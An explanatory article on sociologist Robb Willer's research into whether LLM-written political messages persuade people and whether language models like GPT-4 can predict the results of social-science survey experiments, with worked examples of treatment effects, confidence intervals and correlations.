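# Robb Willer on AI political persuasion and on language models that predict social-science experiments

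## Who Robb Willer is and how his group studies AI

Robb Willer is an American sociologist and social psychologist at Stanford University who studies political persuasion and polarization in the United States. Since 2022 his research group has also studied large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as GPT-4 that learn from large amounts of text and respond to prompts with text. The group has mainly asked whether political messages written by an LLM change people's minds, and whether an LLM can predict the result of an experiment on people without having seen that result.

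Willer is Professor of Sociology at Stanford University, with courtesy (secondary) appointments in psychology and organizational behavior. According to Stanford's profile *Robb Willer*, he heads the Politics and Social Change Lab and the AI for Public Benefit Lab. He also co-directs the Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society. He earned his doctorate at Cornell in 2006 and taught at the University of California, Berkeley, before moving his lab to Stanford in 2013.

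Older sources call the first of these labs the Polarization and Social Change Lab, which has the same abbreviation as the new name, PASCL. No announcement gives the date of the change. The lab's job advertisement *Social Science Research Coordinator*, with closing dates in November 2023 and August 2024, uses the old name. The change probably came between August 2024 and November 2025, by which time the new name was in use.

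Willer says the AI for Public Benefit Lab tests how AI can benefit people and civic life and studies its risks. Its projects include an AI voter guide and structured AI conversations meant to raise people's happiness. According to the lab's *About* page, its members also use LLM forecasts to help them choose which ideas deserve a larger study with real people. In 2026 the lab won a grant to build a "social science simulator", a free model trained on tens of thousands of real responses from past survey experiments, which would let researchers preview a study's likely results. The group is therefore testing whether LLMs can predict experiments while building a product that depends on their ability to do so. This makes checks by outsiders more valuable, though it is no reason to distrust the group's tests.

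### Persuasion research before AI

Much of Willer's earlier work concerns moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy using the audience's values instead of the speaker's. For instance, someone who wants conservatives to back a carbon tax might appeal to patriotism and the duty to pass on the country in good order instead of to global fairness. Willer and Matthew Feinberg, a former member of his lab, reviewed the technique in 2019. Later papers listed in the Politics and Social Change Lab's *Publications* apply it to immigration (2022) and to economically progressive candidates (2023). But when Nick Stagnaro and colleagues used it in 2023 to make Republicans care more about accuracy, the Republicans' belief in false news did not fall.

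Separate studies of persuasion are hard to compare because their participants, questions and dates differ. A megastudy avoids this problem by testing many interventions against the same outcome in one very large experiment. In July 2021 the lab launched a megastudy called the Strengthening Democracy Challenge. It tested 25 short interventions, such as videos and informational messages, from academics and practitioners. Jan Voelkel, then Willer's graduate student, was first author of the resulting paper, published in *Science* in 2024.

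The megastudy measured partisan animosity (dislike of the other party's supporters) and anti-democratic attitudes (such as tolerance for one's own party breaking democratic rules). The distinction matters because Voelkel, Willer and others had reported in 2022 that an intervention can reduce hostility between parties without improving attitudes to democracy. The megastudy partly supported this finding. *How to reduce partisan animosity*, Grossmann's 2023 interview with Willer, reports that many of the 25 treatments reduced animosity, but only some reduced support for undemocratic practices.

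In a 2024 paper, James Chu, Willer and colleagues compared academics' and practitioners' forecasts of which of the 25 treatments would work. Practitioners identified more of the treatments that worked (they were more "sensitive"), while academics were better at ruling out those that did not (they were more "specific").

The AI questions are closely related to this work, because persuasion researchers need people to write messages and judge which ones are worth testing, and an LLM might do either job far more cheaply. Some of the same researchers also worked on both. Hui "Max" Bai and Ashwini Ashokkumar joined the lab as postdoctoral fellows in March 2021, according to the Politics and Social Change Lab's *Lab News*. Bai later became first author of the group's main paper on AI-written messages, with Voelkel second. Ashokkumar and Luke Hewitt became joint first authors of its main paper on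 prediction.

### How a survey experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to see different material and then ask them all the same questions.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a 200-word message raises support for a lower speed limit in cities. She recruits 1,000 adults, and each rates the policy from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support). A computer then randomly assigns 500 of them to read the message and the other 500, the control group, to read something unrelated, such as a short history of glassmaking. Afterward, everyone rates the policy again.

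Average support rises from 50 to 55 among those who read the message and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The treatment effect is the difference between these changes, 5 − 1 = 4 points on the policy support scale. Without the control group, the researcher would have credited the message with all 5 points, although one came from something else, perhaps from people thinking about the question twice. Because people are assigned at random, the groups differ only by chance in age, party, driving habits and everything else that might matter. The researcher could skip the first rating and compare the two groups' averages at the end, but people's initial support varies widely, and subtracting each person's first rating usually gives a much more precise estimate.

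Bai and colleagues used the same design, according to Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. They also preregistered their experiments, which means they publicly filed their study and analysis plans before collecting data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the most favorable one.

The 4 points are an average, so everyone may have moved a little, or a tenth of the readers may have moved 40 points while the rest stayed put. They are also an estimate, because a different 1,000 people would have given a somewhat different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that the data are compatible with. If individual changes have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 points, the standard error of the effect is √(20²/500 + 20²/500), or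 about 1.26 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 1.5 to 6.5 points. With only 50 people in each group, the same 4-point result would have an interval from −3.8 to 11.8, which includes zero, so the researcher could not rule out that the message had no effect.

Intervals matter just as much for comparing two messages. If an LLM wrote the first message, and a third group of 500 read a human-written one with an effect of 3 points, the LLM's lead would be 1 point, with an interval from −1.5 to 3.5. The experiment would be too small to show which message was more persuasive. It also wouldn't show that they were equally persuasive, because an LLM advantage of 3 points would still fit the data.

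Tests of prediction need one more tool, because they compare whole lists of effects. Suppose five messages have true effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists rise and fall together:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x stands for the true effects, y for the predictions, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages. The top of the fraction is 20 and the bottom is √(10 × 40), which is also 20, so r = 1. The correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice the true effect. The formula divides by the spread of both lists, so multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change r. Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change it either, so predictions of 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 would also give r = 1.

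A campaign that only wants the best of the five messages can rely on the doubled predictions, because the order is right. But they would mislead a researcher deciding how many participants to recruit. The number needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so someone who expects 8 points when the truth is 4 will recruit about a quarter of the people required. The doubling in the example is realistic. The economist Steve Bickley, who was not involved in the research, named effects "around twice as big as the real results" as a central weakness of GPT-4's forecasts.

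Sampling error, by contrast, lowers the correlation, because measured effects include chance errors that even a perfect forecaster couldn't predict. If a researcher tested each of many messages like these five in its own 1,000-person experiment, perfect forecasts of the true effects would correlate with the measured effects at only about 0.75. Researchers therefore often report an adjusted correlation, which corrects for sampling error and is usually higher than the raw one. Raw and adjusted correlations aren't directly comparable.

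### Human readers and simulated participants

In one branch of the AI work, real people read text by an LLM and researchers measure whether it changes their views. Bai and colleagues varied the text and did not tell readers who had written it. "The only thing that varied was the content of the essays," Willer said in Stanford Report's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025). In a separate project also based at Stanford's business school, Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave everyone the same arguments and changed only the stated author. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in Willer's group also studied authorship labels, which tell readers whether an AI or a person wrote a message.

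Such experiments give direct evidence of cause and effect, because participants are assigned at random and the answers come from real people. They are weaker evidence about persuasion in ordinary life. Participants read a message because a survey shows it to them, and they rate the policy immediately afterwards. Outside the survey, they might scroll past the message or see three opposing ones the same day. Their ratings also don't show how they would vote. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, the human writers were lay people, so a tie with them doesn't show that AI would match professional speechwriters.

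In the other branch, an LLM takes the place of new participants, and researchers check its answers against completed experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples. They prompted an LLM to answer as a person with a stated age, sex, race, education and politics who had just seen the material from one of the experiments. They repeated this for many simulated people and for each version of the material. Subtracting the average simulated answer under one version from the average under another gives a predicted treatment effect. Researchers can then correlate the predicted effects with the real ones.

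An LLM's training data may include a study's published paper, in which case the model is repeating the result rather than predicting it. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's training-data cutoff, the date after which no new text was added to its training data. They also compared the model's predictions with pooled forecasts by people, because a correlation that sounds high may be no better than an informed guess. Chu and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison possible for the megastudy.

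Predicting an effect is a different task from predicting an opinion, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. If an LLM estimates support for the speed limit at 70 points when the real figure is 50, its estimate of public opinion is badly wrong. But if it makes the same 20-point error for the control group and for those who read the message, the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, and the predicted effect may be exactly right. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) finds that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. This does not contradict good forecasts of average treatment effects. It is a stronger warning against using simulated participants as an opinion poll, or to predict how a message would affect one group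 and not another.

A successful forecast doesn't show whether the model's own writing persuades anyone, and it doesn't explain why a message works. Bickley makes the second point by drawing on Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, who have warned of "illusions of understanding", where useful output leads researchers to think they understand more than they do. The evidence is also limited to experiments like those in the archive, which mostly showed text to Americans in surveys. Researchers still have to run the experiment to learn whether a forecast for a new kind of intervention was right.

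### The main papers

The models used in these papers are older than the publication dates may suggest. Bai and colleagues ran their experiments in late 2022 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A preprint was out by February 2023, when Stanford HAI's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023) reported on it, and the journal version came out in 2025. The prediction paper first circulated under a different title, with Hewitt's name before Ashokkumar's. Its main results concern GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The AI papers below also appear in AI for Public Benefit Lab's *Papers* or on Willer's website.

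- 2019: Feinberg and Willer, *Moral Reframing*, in *Social and Personality Psychology Compass*. A review of the technique.
- 2024: Voelkel and colleagues, *Megastudy Testing 25 Treatments to Reduce Anti-Democratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*, in *Science*.
- 2024: Chu and colleagues, the comparison of forecasts by academics and practitioners, in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.
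- 2025: Bai, Voelkel, Muldowney, Eichstaedt and Willer, *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, in *Nature Communications*.
- 2026: Gallegos and colleagues, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, in *PNAS Nexus*.
- 2026: Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, in *Nature*.
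- Working paper, in the press by November 2024: Park and colleagues, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. The simulated participants here stand for 1,052 particular people, whom the researchers interviewed about their lives.
- Working paper, undated: Costello, Pennycook, Willer and Rand, *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*.

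## Experiments in which people read AI-written political messages

In November and December 2022, Bai and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans to test whether GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could write messages that shift people's views on policy. The messages shifted views about as much as messages written by ordinary people did. Most later studies of AI persuasion examine whether that result holds for readers who know that an AI wrote the text, in conversations, with newer models and against expert human opponents.

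### AI-written and human-written messages compared

The first experiment concerned a ban on smoking in public places and the second a ban on assault weapons. Both had four conditions:

- AI: one of 50 messages from an LLM, which the researchers had simply asked for a persuasive message of about 200 words (smoking) or 250 words (weapons).
- Human: one of 50 messages by people recruited through the survey platform Prolific, who received the same request.
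- AI, picked by a person: 300 other people each read five of the AI messages and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade.
- Control: a text on an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

The researchers promised $100 to the human writer whose message most persuaded real readers. Writers and pickers had to support the policy themselves, rating it at least 60 out of 100. The third experiment had only the AI and control conditions, and covered a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration.

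The table gives the treatment effects against the control group, in points on the policy support scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Message | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban | Four other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) |
| Human | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | – |
| AI, picked by a person | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) | – |

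None of the intervals includes zero, so the evidence that AI text changed people's answers is strong. The evidence that AI and human messages were equally persuasive is somewhat weaker. The AI messages' effect was 0.26 points larger on smoking (interval for AI minus human, −1.60 to 2.12) and 0.52 points smaller on weapons (−1.74 to 0.70). A human advantage of 1.7 points on weapons would still fit the data, and that is nearly the size of the AI messages' whole effect. The AI messages were also almost a fifth longer on average, which may have helped them.

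Having a person pick the AI message may have made it more persuasive. Across the two experiments, picked AI messages beat randomly chosen ones by 0.94 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88. That result is borderline, but picking messages is closer to what a campaign would do, since few campaigns would send out text that nobody had read.

The experiments have limits beyond their use of lay writers, a single reading and immediate ratings. Every message argued for its policy, and most of the policies are ones that Democrats tend to favor, so the experiments don't show whether an LLM could talk people out of a policy or argue a conservative position equally well. The models are also very old now. Bai and colleagues compared their GPT-3 messages with GPT-4 messages from late 2023, found the language similar and inferred that the effects would probably persist. Similar language is only indirect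 evidence of similar persuasiveness, and later experiments with newer models are a better guide.

### What readers thought of the author

In the weapons experiment, Bai and colleagues asked readers who they thought had written the text. Of those who had read an AI-written message, 94.4% chose some kind of human author, compared with 94.7% of those who had read a human-written one. The readers couldn't tell the difference, although few people in December 2022 had much reason to suspect an AI.

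On 101-point scales, readers rated AI authors as better informed (by 3.6 points), more logical (3.5) and less angry (7.3) than human authors, and as making less use of vivid storytelling (9.4). Consistent with these ratings, the AI messages almost never used "I" and scored much higher on a software measure of analytic language. Readers saw no clear difference in warmth, morality or creativity.

The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the persuasion came through these impressions. The results suggested that AI messages persuaded people partly by seeming factual, logical and calm, and human messages partly by seeming unique and original. The estimated contributions were all below one point.

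This is weak evidence that readers' impressions of an author changed their opinions. The researchers randomly assigned the message but could not randomly assign the impression each reader formed of its author. Readers rated the author after reading, so some may have called the author logical because the message had already persuaded them. Other differences between the texts, including length, could also have affected both the impression and the opinion. Bai and colleagues advise caution too. Walsh's (2025) Stanford business school article, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, goes beyond the data when it reports that participants attributed the power of human appeals to narrative and personal experience. Participants described the authors, and the researchers linked those descriptions to persuasion.

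### Did the messages mainly move people who already agreed?

Willer has warned that AI messages could increase polarization, partly because they had more effect on people who already supported the policy. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of the smoking and weapons experiments together. For each additional point of prior support, the effect of an AI message was 0.05 points larger (0.02 to 0.08). Someone who started at 80 would therefore move 2.5 points more (50 × 0.05) than someone who started at 30, a difference about as large as the average effect.

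The result is tentative. Bai and colleagues tested several such patterns and had not predicted this one. The corresponding figure was 0.00 for human messages and only 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) for AI messages picked by a person. The picked messages came from the same pools of 50, so they should have shown a similar pattern if the cause were AI writing in general. The two intervals overlap, so the data don't establish that the picked messages behaved differently, but they also give little support to the idea that AI writing in general appeals more to supporters.

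Strong Democrats moved about 5 points more than strong Republicans after reading AI messages, and about 4 points more after reading human ones. Both policies lean toward Democrats, so the difference may be due more to the policies than to AI. The results also don't show that opponents hardened their views. To show that, the researchers would have needed to find that opponents moved away from the policy, or to test messages on both sides.

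### Telling readers that an AI wrote the message

Bai's readers did not know they were reading AI text. If people discount text they know is AI-written, a law requiring labels might reduce its influence. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this in July 2024 by changing only the stated author of the same text.

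The researchers recruited 1,601 Americans and used four policy claims on which few people hold firm views: that geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) is too risky to consider, that importing drugs undermines safety controls, that colleges should pay athletes salaries, and that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. GPT-4o wrote one short message for each claim, with statistics and an expert quotation, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told participants that the message came from an "expert AI model" or a human "policy expert", or named no author.

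Compared with no label, the AI label changed persuasion by only 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). This comparison matters most for a labeling law, because human-written text would normally carry no label. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered persuasion by 1.04 points (−2.89 to 0.80), but that interval also includes zero. Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share the message didn't differ significantly either.

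A large penalty for AI authorship is unlikely in this setting, but the data don't rule out a small one. Gallegos and colleagues chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Their results are still consistent with an AI label making messages 1.7 points less persuasive than no label, which could matter in a close referendum.

Gallegos and colleagues report that 94.6% of people shown the AI label believed it, as did 89.3% of those shown the human label, or 92.0% for the two together. The abstract of the preprint (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) gave 94.6% for both labels, and the Stanford lab's web page, *AI and Persuasion*, still shows that figure. "Believed" is a generous term, because the preprint's appendix says people passed the check if they named the right kind of author or if they hadn't questioned who the author was until the survey asked. When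 the researchers dropped those who failed, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points (−0.10 to 3.74). But dropping people for how they reacted to a label partly undoes the random assignment, so the full sample gives the better estimate.

Older readers may be an exception. Among participants above the median age, the AI label lowered persuasion by 3.13 points compared with the human label (0.46 to 5.80). "Older" is relative here, since the average participant was 40. The researchers corrected for testing two age groups but not for testing four other characteristics, and a direct test of whether the label's effect changed with age was not statistically significant. The difference between the AI label and no label among older readers was only 1.36 points, with an interval that includes zero. The result is worth testing again with more people over 60, but it isn't yet a basis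 for policy.

#### Why the 9.74-point shift is not comparable

Participants moved 9.74 points toward the messages on average. This is about three times the effects that Bai and colleagues found, but the studies differed too much to show that GPT-4o was three times as persuasive as GPT-3. Gallegos and colleagues wanted to compare labels, so everyone read a persuasive message and there was no control group. The 9.74 points are the whole change between the first rating and the second, like the 5 points in the speed-limit example and not the 4-point treatment effect. The second question also reminded participants of their first answer. Gallegos and colleagues chose obscure policies because people's views on them shift more easily, while Bai and colleagues included gun control.

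#### Labels in other settings

The result may not hold for plainer labels, since "expert AI model" implies competence in a way that "AI-generated" does not. It also does not apply to images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A plausible reason is that a photograph persuades as a record of something real, whereas an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. Evidence on text is also mixed. A review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect.

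### Opposing arguments credited to an AI

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025), by other researchers at Stanford, seems to contradict Gallegos and colleagues. In four preregistered experiments, about 2,100 people read arguments against their own position, credited either to an AI or to a human.

Two of the experiments used a message about universal healthcare. Readers considered ChatGPT less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than either another study participant or an expert on the topic. In the third experiment, readers were more open to an opposing message on vaccination, and more willing to share it, when they thought it came from the chatbot Bard rather than a social media influencer. In the fourth, on gun control, people who thought the message came from Google's model PaLM 2 rated the other side at 40.5 on a warmth scale, compared with 36.0 among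 those who thought it came from an advocacy group.

The two sets of results mostly don't conflict, because they concern different outcomes. People can be open to an argument without accepting it, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary. Their participants also disagreed with the message from the start, while most of those in the labeling experiment probably had no strong view. The human sources differed too. People are easily suspicious of an influencer or an advocacy group, and without an unlabeled condition, Lu and colleagues can't separate trust in AI from distrust of those particular sources.

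The results on sharing conflict somewhat. An AI source increased sharing in the experiments that found greater openness to AI, but made no difference to it in the labeling experiment. On obscure policies, the labeling data are compatible with an AI advantage over a human expert of at most 0.8 points, which limits how much persuasion the extra openness could add there. An experiment that measured attitude change on contested issues, with an unlabeled condition and readers on both sides, would settle most of these questions. Tormala pointed out to Walsh that the research doesn't consider whether the information is accurate, so greater openness to AI could help false claims as well as true ones.

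### Conversation instead of a single message

In *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook, Willer and Rand tried to use AI to automate deep canvassing. In deep canvassing, a canvasser has a long, personal conversation with someone and encourages them to take another person's perspective. This can reduce prejudice durably, but it takes a lot of trained labor.

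The researchers randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with an AI about undocumented immigration or, as a control, about smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14 standard deviations. These effects are small. The average person in the treated group would be less prejudiced than about 55% of the control group, instead of 50%. But five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale. No human canvassers took part, so the experiment doesn't show how an AI compares with them.

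People changed most in conversations where they acknowledged having little experience of immigration and the AI then told an immigrant's story. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. The researchers did not randomly assign these exchanges, so people who readily admit a lack of experience may simply have been easier to influence.

A much larger project had contrasting results. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues, and varied the strategy in the model's instructions. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting agreement 2.29 points more than a bare instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which Willer helped to develop, and deep canvassing both did worse than the bare instruction. The smaller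 project measured prejudice against a group of people, whereas this one measured agreement with policy statements, and stories may well be better suited to reducing prejudice. Still, the larger project is a reason not to assume that techniques from human persuasion will make an AI more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations persuaded people more than a single 200-word message from the same model, by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the single messages moved people by about 7 points, compared with 2 to 4 points in Bai's experiments, although the country and the issues were different. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

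Not every study has found that conversation helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's arguments on Americans about immigration and about teachers' views in the classroom. All the approaches moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither a six-turn conversation nor a message tailored to the reader clearly beat one generic message. The experiments could have detected a difference of 2 points. The lack of a clear difference may be because both topics are bitterly contested, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

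### AI against expert persuaders

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined seven studies, including Bai's, that compared the persuasiveness of LLMs and people. They found no overall difference (0.02 standard deviations, −0.05 to 0.09), but results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. The average mostly reflects older systems, because the search ended in May 2025 and five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

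*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in text conversations with British participants. The AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7). It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity. Luke Hewitt, joint first author of the Willer group's prediction paper, co-authored this study and the 2025 one.

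Writing more and faster seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The written format probably also favored the AI, since canvassers usually work by voice or face to face.

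Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Long exposure may not make up for this decline. In November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

These experiments supersede two of Bai and colleagues' conclusions. Bai and colleagues found that AI was about as persuasive as lay people, but current models are more persuasive than lay people in conversation. The 2026 study did not test single written messages, so the 8-point lead may not apply to them. Bai and colleagues also suggested that human experts might still write more persuasive appeals, and that campaigns with little money might therefore use AI the most. AI is now more persuasive than experts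 in text conversation, so well-funded campaigns have just as much reason to use it. The evidence on prior agreement has also changed. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began with relatively low agreement and 3.7 among those with relatively high agreement, perhaps partly because the latter had less room to move. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly reinforces what people already believe.

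## Tests of whether a language model can predict experimental results

Willer's group has also tested whether an LLM can forecast the results of experiments like the persuasion studies without human participants. In the main study, published in *Nature* in July 2026, Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4's forecasts with 469 treatment effects from 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. GPT-4 predicted well which effects would be larger, but it greatly overstated the size of the effects. Its forecasts were less accurate for a second archive of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, though about as accurate there as pooled forecasts by experts.

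The *Nature* abstract describes the main correlation as strong but gives no figure. The correlations and error sizes below come from the first version of the study, which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues circulated in August 2024 as *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. That version also covered 70 experiments, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants, but only nine megastudies, with 346 effects.

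### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

The experiments came from a US National Science Foundation initiative, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a critical review of simulated participants.

Suppose the archive included the speed-limit experiment described earlier, in which the message raised support by 4 points. The prediction would work like this:

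1. The researchers write a short profile of a person, such as a 45-year-old Black woman with a college degree who votes Democratic.
2. They give GPT-4 the profile, the message and the policy question with its 0 to 100 scale, and ask how this person would answer.
3. They repeat this with many profiles that together resemble the US adult population, vary the wording of the instructions, and average the answers. Say the average is 62.
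4. They do the same with the control group's text about glassmaking. Say the average is 55.
5. They subtract one average from the other, which gives a predicted effect of 7 points, and compare it with the measured 4.

Averaging over many prompts matters because a single answer may depend on how the prompt happened to be worded. The researchers also never ask GPT-4 which text is more persuasive.

### Accuracy across the 70 experiments

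In the 2024 version, GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. GPT-4 probably did not achieve this by repeating results from its training data, because the correlation was higher for studies that had not been published or posted by the training-data cutoff (0.90) than for published ones (0.74).

The two sets contain different experiments, and correlations tend to be higher when effects are more spread out, so the gap doesn't mean that GPT-4 is better at predicting new studies. GPT-4 had also presumably learned from older studies of similar ideas, and its accuracy might be lower for an idea that nobody has studied. Its results can still be called forecasts, because human experts use the same kind of knowledge.

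The researchers also asked 2,659 lay people to forecast results. Their pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the measured effects, and averaging GPT-4's forecasts with theirs raised the correlation to 0.88. This gain suggests that GPT-4 and people make somewhat different errors. Pooling cancels many individual mistakes, so the pooled forecasts are harder to beat than one person's guess. The 2024 version described GPT-4 as equaling or surpassing human forecasters, while the *Nature* version more cautiously calls its accuracy "similar" to theirs. GPT-4's lead of 0.06 in one archive is weak evidence that it forecasts better in general.

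Another team, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), found much the same in a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. In *Can large language models help predict results*, they report that the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 experts. It was only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, so forecasting ability can differ greatly from one generation of models to the next.

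### The size of the effects

GPT-4's predictions were most accurate when the researchers multiplied them by 0.56. This cut the typical error from 10.9 points to 5.3. The correlation stayed at 0.85, as it would under any such rescaling.

The correction depends on human data, because the researchers needed the results of completed experiments to find the figure of 0.56. Another model or kind of experiment may need a different figure. The error of 5.3 points is also larger than the 2 to 4 points by which Bai's messages shifted opinion. The typical error may be smaller for experiments with small effects, but a campaign could not safely use such a forecast to distinguish a message that shifts opinion by 2 points from one that shifts it by 5.

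### Choosing among similar interventions

In the 2024 version, the correlation within megastudies was 0.47 for survey experiments and 0.27 for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. Both are much lower than 0.85, partly because a high correlation is easier to achieve when unlike experiments are pooled.

Suppose one experiment tests three messages with true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, and another tests three with true effects of 11, 12 and 13. A model predicts 2, 3 and 2 for the first and 12, 13 and 12 for the second. Within each experiment, the correlation between predicted and true effects is zero, so the predictions don't help rank the messages. But the correlation across all six messages is 0.98, because the predictions separate the experiment with large effects from the one with small effects.

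The 0.85 correlation pools effects from 70 experiments on many topics, so some of it probably comes from differences of this kind. But within a megastudy, the effects are often close together, so sampling error can easily change their order. A campaign or health agency choosing the best of 25 draft messages is in the same situation.

A correlation of 0.47 can be useful. If the true effects of 25 messages follow a bell curve and forecasts correlate with them at 0.47, the message with the highest forecast will on average be about 0.9 standard deviations better than a message picked at random. With a correlation of 0.27, the gain is about 0.5 standard deviations. Experts predicted no better than GPT-4 in the *Nature* version's 15 megastudies, so an organization that relies on expert judgment would lose little accuracy by using GPT-4 instead, and would save a good deal of time.

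Some reports of success with field experiments give the percentage of correct predictions, which can't be compared with a correlation such as 0.27. *The AI interviewer*, for example, cites work by Chen and colleagues with about 78% accuracy over 276 field experiments in economics. That figure doesn't show whether a model can rank similar interventions.

### Differences between groups

GPT-4 predicted average effects fairly well in every demographic group the researchers examined, although Bickley points out that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. Predicting how an effect differs between groups is harder. If a message raises support by 5 points among women and 3 among men, a forecaster who predicts 4 for both is off by only one point each time but misses the difference. In the 2024 version, the raw correlations between predicted and measured differences were near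 zero for both sex and party.

Sampling error partly explains the near-zero correlations. The speed-limit experiment had a standard error of 1.26 points for its overall effect. If half the participants are women, the standard error is 1.79 points for the effect within each sex and 2.53 for the difference between the sexes. Many real differences are smaller than that, so even perfect forecasts of them would correlate weakly with the measurements. The correlations therefore don't prove that GPT-4 can't predict group differences, but they don't support using it to target messages at particular groups.

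Like the exaggerated group differences Smith reported, a result from Cui and colleagues counts against such use. *The AI interviewer* summarizes their project, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

### Newer models

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but its successors are harder to test. Hewitt told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that this is because newer training data include more of the completed studies and some models can search the web. Hewitt suggested that researchers might need an archive of studies that had never been online.

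The economist Eva Vivalt solved this another way, by using results that came out after each model's cutoff and turning off web search. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Vivalt gave six models the public plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized experiments, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested on 862 effects from 21 papers that had appeared since May 2026.

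Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a 0 to 100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 1.3 points. Guessing the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. By mean squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily, Astra was 39% better than that guess and 29% better than GPT-5.1 on the same effects. The other newer models were almost as accurate as Astra.

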